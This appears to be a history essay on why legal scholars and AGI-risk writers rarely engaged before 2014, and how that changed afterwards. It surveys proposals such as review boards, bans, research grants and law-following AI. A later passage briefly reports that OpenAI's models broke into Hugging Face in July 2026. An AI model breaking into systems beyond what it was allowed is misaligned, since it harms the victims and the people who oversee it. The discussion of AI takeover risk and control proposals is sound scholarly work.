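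By 2013 there were enough proposals for a long survey, which Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote for MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. A journal later published it as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). They covered proposals ranging from ignoring the danger to banning AGI, and gave their own opinion of each group.

**Legal and economic controls.** The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about what AGIs want and more about whether they obey the law. If AGIs trade for what they want and rely on property law in dealing with one another, they have a reason to respect human property too. People could then live like pensioners, who keep their savings although they no longer work and younger people could overpower them. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that AGIs might have no reason to keep people around once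 people had hardly any power. They cited Britain's working horses, which numbered over three million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as engines replaced them. They concluded that giving AGIs a place within human institutions would not guarantee the survival of human values, and they left legal and economic controls off their list of the most promising responses.

The comparison with horses is a little unfair to Hanson, because horses never owned property or had a court to protect it. But it shows what happens to a group that depends on its usefulness, and property rights protect people only if someone is able and willing to enforce them.

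Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed review boards that could supervise AGI research, limit its funding, or ban it completely. Posner's idea of a catastrophic-risks board was similar. The main objections were that most academics did not yet take AGI seriously, so governments were unlikely to act soon, and that law tends to lag behind technology. Rules for particular products, such as trading programs, would probably not cover basic research on AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless supported regulation in general, though they did not know which kind would work best. They noted that countries had managed to regulate many other technologies, and they considered an arms race to build AGI one of the worst possible outcomes.

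**Support for safe research.** McGinnis's proposed grants were the main example. They avoid most of the objections to boards because they don't require anyone to find or stop hidden projects, but for the same reason they do nothing about developers who never apply. Sotala and Yampolskiy treated funding as one form of research regulation and gave it the same general approval as other forms, so they did not have to choose between McGinnis's grants and the boards he opposed. A government could do both, and the boards would probably work better if public money had already produced some safety tests for them to use.

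Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected a ban on AGI as unworkable, though it would remove the danger if everybody obeyed it. They thought a ban would have the same problems as ordinary regulation, but worse, and they knew of no case in which the world had permanently given up a technology with so many uses. Anthony Berglas, one of the writers they discussed, had proposed restricting computer hardware instead, but he later told them he no longer believed this could be done effectively.

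Their final list puts regulation among the most promising responses for the short to medium term, alongside merging people with machines, confining AGIs, and designing them to be easier to control from outside. For the long term they preferred to give AGIs good values, by having them learn human values or building them to be like people. Treating regulation as a way to gain time for the technical work was a considerable change from 2001, when the same institute had published Yudkowsky's minus sign against it.

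The survey gives less detail on how to regulate than its verdict might suggest. It reports who proposed a board or an agency and roughly what powers it would have, but it contains no draft statute and does not explain how an inspector would recognise AGI research or what evidence would justify stopping it. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most detailed proposal so far was perhaps a treaty that Grant Wilson outlined in a 2013 law review article. Under the treaty, a body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave reasonable cause for concern. If it did, the signatory countries would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

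## Why legal scholars and AGI-risk writers rarely engaged

Before 2014, AGI-risk writers discussed very few ideas from law reviews in any detail. The main ones were Wilson's proposal for a treaty and McGinnis's proposal for grants. Legal scholars discussed the ideas of AGI-risk writers even less, and most of that discussion came from McGinnis.

### Who cited whom

Seven of the 72 footnotes in McGinnis's essay cite the Singularity Institute, and all seven refer to *Creating Friendly AI*, a nine-year-old document. He never names Yudkowsky, who wrote it. He did not cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which suggested possible legislation, or Omohundro's warning from the same year about machines that seek power, which anyone at the institute could have pointed out to him. He wrote that the institute "seems to suggest a hands-off approach", which sounds as if he had read a web page but had not spoken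 to its author.

He found little more in his own field. In a footnote he remarked that AI had "not bulked large in legal scholarship", and he named only one earlier article, Solum's. He mentioned neither Karnow's registry nor Posner's book.

AGI-risk writers did know about Posner. "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a 2012 chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm, cites nine works for the claim that a self-improving AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous. One is by Posner, and another is by David Friedman, an economist who taught at a law school. *ai risk bibliography draft*, posted on the forum LessWrong, lists the first chapter of Posner's book, which describes the dangers. His plans for a review board and a science court come later in the book. These writers cited a federal judge on whether AI was dangerous, which was outside his expertise, rather than on what a government could do about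 it.

| Work | What it cites from the other group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| McGinnis (2010) | *Creating Friendly AI*, in seven footnotes | To define friendly AI and argue that it is feasible |
| Yudkowsky (2008), on strategy and legislation | No legal work | |
| Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), opening | Posner and Friedman | To show that others saw the danger |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) | McGinnis and Wilson | To survey what governments might do |

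Harris found in a history of research on AI rights that even people working on the same question often seemed unaware of each other, which makes these numbers less surprising. In 2007 the philosopher Steve Petersen called the ethics of robot servants "strangely neglected", but he had missed most of the earlier writing on legal rights for machines. William Lycan argued in a 1985 article that artificial humans would have the same moral rights as people, and the only other author who ever cited it was writing about abortion. An earlier systematic search that Harris helped to run found nothing of much depth before McNally and Inayatullah's 1988 paper, so it apparently missed Lehman-Wilzig's article, even though the 1988 paper quotes that article at length.

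Harris was studying AI rights, so none of this is direct evidence about regulation. But if philosophers who shared a question kept overlooking one another's work, hostility isn't needed to explain why lawyers and AGI-risk writers, who mostly asked different questions, did the same. There was also very little to cite. In 2008, someone looking for legal work on dangerous AI would have found a few pages by Posner, along with a good deal of work on whether a machine could be a trustee.

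### Did AGI seem too far away?

Several of the lawyers said they engaged little partly because advanced AI seemed far off. Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they needed decades of further science, Solum found the danger remote, and Darling thought it premature to debate the rights of robots with human-like minds. By contrast, McGinnis, the lawyer who engaged most, expected the hardware for strong AI fairly soon.

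Lawyers did, however, write about machines that might never be built. Solum's AI plaintiff and Hubbard's university computer were no closer to existing than a dangerous superintelligence was, yet each author spent a whole article on such a machine. So distance in time can't be the only reason they wrote so little about what these machines might do to people.

Distance also explains only why legal scholars rarely engaged. The AGI-risk writers thought the problem was urgent enough to work on immediately, which should have made them more interested in what the law could do.

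### Waiting for a plaintiff

Lawyers are trained on disputes, and legal scholars wrote about AI using everyday examples. Wein started with Mr Stagg and the cash machine, Calo with vacuum cleaners, and Chopra and White with online shops. Even the most speculative articles involved a plaintiff and a defendant. If a machine escaped everyone's control, there would be no functioning court in which to sue, so this scenario was a poor example for anyone who reasons from cases.

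None of the lawyers gave this as their reason for avoiding the subject. It is inferred from their choice of examples, but legal writing on nanotechnology supports it. McGinnis cites two law journal articles from 2007 on regulating nanotechnology, one of them in connection with tiny machines that copy themselves until they have destroyed the Earth. That scenario was at least as far-fetched as a hostile AGI. But manufacturers were already putting nanoparticles in sunscreen and pesticides, and the particles might be harming people, so a lawyer could write about existing products and mention the more extreme scenario in passing.

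In 2007, existing AI gave legal scholars no clear starting point for regulating advanced AI. Chess programs had not hurt anyone, and they were not obviously early versions of something that could wipe out humanity. Robots had hurt people, which may be why robot law grew so much faster than the law of advanced AI.

The habit of starting from disputes can't have entirely prevented legal scholars from writing about AI, because lawyers sometimes write about harm that has not happened yet, and legislatures regulate pollution before anyone can prove who will fall ill. Posner used cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't require a plaintiff, so how distant AI seemed was the more important reason he left it out.

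### If regulation was bound to fail, why ask a lawyer?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that he expected any rules Congress adopted for AI to be unworkable. It would have been natural to conclude that consulting lawyers was pointless, though he did not write this. A team that hopes to build a friendly AI before anyone else has more use for another mathematician than for an expert in administrative law.

Yudkowsky's 2003 exchange with Hibbard over naming an enforceable rule may have suffered from this lack of engagement. Karnow had published his registry proposal seven years earlier. It probably would not have satisfied Yudkowsky, since it contained no test for whether an AI was friendly. But it was far more specific than anything in the exchange, and the two men could have argued about whether such a test could be added.

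Doubts about regulation brought one lawyer, McGinnis, closer to the institute. He agreed with it that bans were unwise, and *Creating Friendly AI* gave him an alternative to propose. A law professor who favoured strict rules would have found little in the paper to use.

By 2013 the institute's position had softened, and Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed two law review articles in their survey. That is roughly what one would expect if pessimism had been keeping AGI-risk writers away from legal work. But Sotala and Yampolskiy aimed to cover every kind of response, so they would have had to look at legal proposals whatever they thought of them.

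### Different journals

*Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 post, lists five peer-reviewed publications by the Singularity Institute from 2000 to 2011. One was in a book on AGI, two were in the proceedings of an AGI conference, and two were in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Eight more had appeared in 2012 by the time of the post. None of the first five was in a law journal, and much of the institute's other writing was on websites that few law professors read. Legal scholars sent their work to student editors, who had no particular reason to know about AGI conferences.

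But *Global Catastrophic Risks* also contained a chapter by Posner. Although he and Yudkowsky had written about the same kind of disaster, the shared book does not seem to have led to any exchange between them.

Access was not much of an obstacle either, at least by 2010. McGinnis remarked in a footnote that law review publishing had changed more in six years than in the previous fifty. Authors were posting drafts online, often long before publication, and the major reviews had added online sections. His own essay appeared in one of these, and he had read *Creating Friendly AI* free on the institute's website. The two groups published in different places, which explains why they did not come across each other's work by accident, but anyone who looked for it could have found it quickly.

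### Fear of looking foolish

McNally and Inayatullah reported that colleagues had ridiculed their question about robot rights. More than twenty years later, McGinnis still worried that readers would regard machines more intelligent than people as "speculative fantasy". He replied that travel to the moon had also been science fiction until a single government programme achieved it. Unlike an author writing about car safety, he had to show that the technology was possible, so he spent roughly a quarter of the essay arguing that strong AI was plausible before discussing what to do about it.

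Solum called the fear of an AI takeover the "paranoid anthropocentric" argument, which suggests the reception a junior colleague might have expected for raising it. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported in 2013 that most academics did not yet take AGI seriously, which is close to direct evidence that working on the subject could harm a career. Nobody in this literature wrote that they had avoided the subject to protect their career, but people seldom put that in print, so the absence of such statements proves very little.

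The lawyers who did write about catastrophe risked less professionally than most. Posner was a federal judge with life tenure, and McGinnis held an endowed chair.

Writing about strange subjects does not seem, by itself, to have hurt anyone. Solum's article on AI trustees became the standard citation in its field, and student editors were if anything too fond of odd theoretical pieces. Scholars of AI rights did not hide their subject's connection with fiction either. Harris searched the text of 270 publications on the moral standing of artificial beings and found "science fiction" in 37% of them, Asimov in 26% and *Terminator* in about 7%. The embarrassing claim was probably that a machine might kill everyone, because it sounded like a prediction, while a robot asking a court for its freedom could pass as a thought experiment.

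### The people who crossed over

Posner, McGinnis and Josh Storrs Hall are the main exceptions, and all three came to AI from a wider interest in future technology. Posner came to it through a list of possible catastrophes. McGinnis taught a seminar called Law and Accelerating Technology with a colleague, Michael Abramowicz, whom he thanked for their discussions in it. Hall was known for his work on nanotechnology before he wrote *Beyond AI*. None of them started from the case law on defective machines, which adds some support to the idea that legal method kept other lawyers away.

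None of the three started a lasting conversation. AGI-risk writers mostly cited Posner for the danger. McGinnis waited until 2013 for a substantial response from the institute he had disagreed with, and by then the document cited in his footnotes was twelve years old. At We Robot, Hall's discussant was the philosopher Asaro, and most of the other speakers were there to discuss ordinary robots.

More regular exchange would probably have improved the work on both sides. The institute's researchers could have told Karnow why the danger from a program that could rewrite itself was so hard to estimate. Administrative lawyers, who write reporting rules, could have worked out the details of Yudkowsky's suggestion about published safety strategies, such as what should happen to a project whose strategy was hopeless.

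### What changed after 2014

The subject became respectable fairly quickly in 2014. In May, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues warned in the *Independent* newspaper that creating AI might be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. That summer, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which became a bestseller. In October, Elon Musk said at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to think AI needed some regulatory oversight. A law professor writing about dangerous AI could now cite a famous physicist and a book from a university press, whereas McGinnis had cited the website of a small nonprofit.

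Scherer's 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* followed soon after and opened by noting the alarm among scientists and entrepreneurs. He proposed a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. The maker of a certified system would be liable only for negligence, while makers and sellers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable. Like Karnow's plan, this rewarded certification instead of requiring it, but Scherer also wrote about losing control of a machine altogether. He illustrated that danger with an example from Russell and Norvig's introductory textbook. The edition then in use discussed Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, so some of the institute's concerns had reached Scherer through the textbook.

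Other robot-law scholars were unconvinced. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017), Calo wrote that AI posed no existential threat to humanity in anything like the foreseeable future, and he worried that talk of an AI apocalypse would distract policymakers from harms that were already happening. The objection about distance persisted, but Calo was now making it openly, in a law review, against people he evidently thought worth answering. Before 2014 most robot-law scholars had said nothing about superintelligence.

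A group of legal researchers then started the Legal Priorities Project to give lawyers a place to work on the subject. Its 2021 research agenda listed AI alongside other threats to the long-term future, such as engineered diseases. The project later narrowed its focus and became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Christoph Winter of the institute co-wrote both *Radical Optionality* and *Law-Following AI*.

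*Law-Following AI* began as a series of posts that its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, wrote in 2022 on forums used by AI-safety researchers. The full article, with a Yale law professor among its authors, appeared in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025, so the same argument had been published in both AI-safety and legal venues, which had once been separate.

### Which obstacles had gone?

If one of these obstacles had been decisive, engagement should have begun only after it disappeared. The order of events is therefore a rough test, though with so few cases the result can only be suggestive.

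AGI seemed only a little closer when legal scholars began to engage with its risks. Few lawyers expected it soon when Scherer wrote, and Calo still did not expect it in 2017. The Legal Priorities Project published its agenda more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Rapid progress in machine learning surely encouraged this work, but lawyers had begun it while the timing of the danger was still as uncertain as before.

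**The lack of a dispute** also persisted. No court had heard a case about a machine that escaped its developer's control, and Scherer had to borrow his example from a textbook. Concrete incidents came much later. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, lawyers had the kind of material they are used to: a victim, a company that admitted responsibility and an argument about compensation. LawAI had existed for years by then, so a shortage of disputes may have kept the field small, but it did not prevent it from starting.

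Pessimism about regulation had already weakened by 2013, before most of the new legal work appeared. In 2014, Musk said he wanted a regulator, though he still shared the institute's fear. This fits the idea that AGI-risk writers had seen no use for lawyers, but it does not explain why the lawyers became interested.

Legal scholars and AGI-risk writers still published in separate places in 2016. Scherer published in a law journal, as Solum and Posner's reviewers had, and discussion on the AGI-risk forums continued without him. The gap closed later because people with legal training began to write for both audiences, so the separation looks more like a result of the earlier silence than a cause of it.

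Of the five obstacles, **embarrassment** best fits the timing, since it fell sharply in 2014, shortly before the legal work picked up. The evidence that it held back engagement is still circumstantial. Google bought DeepMind that same year and public attention to AI in general was growing, so nobody can now separate the effect of Hawking's warning from the effect of Google's purchase.

Lack of money was another reason. Before 2014, a lawyer who wanted to work full time on the risks of AGI had almost nowhere to do it. McGinnis wrote one essay between other projects on constitutional law, and Posner was a sitting judge. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, gave out research grants funded largely by Musk. One went to Asaro, who had discussed Hall's paper in Miami three years earlier, for work on how to regulate autonomous agents. The Legal Priorities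 Project then offered lawyers jobs. Harris recommends similar support for AI rights, including specialised journals, conferences and research institutions. We Robot, an annual meeting, had already turned a scattered literature on robots into a field.

The new work also raised questions that lawyers could answer without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. *Law-Following AI* examines whether an AI agent should refuse an unlawful order, and what its developer should owe if it obeys. Lawyers who share Calo's doubts about superintelligence can work on this because AI agents are already doing business, as can those who share Yudkowsky's fears about later systems.
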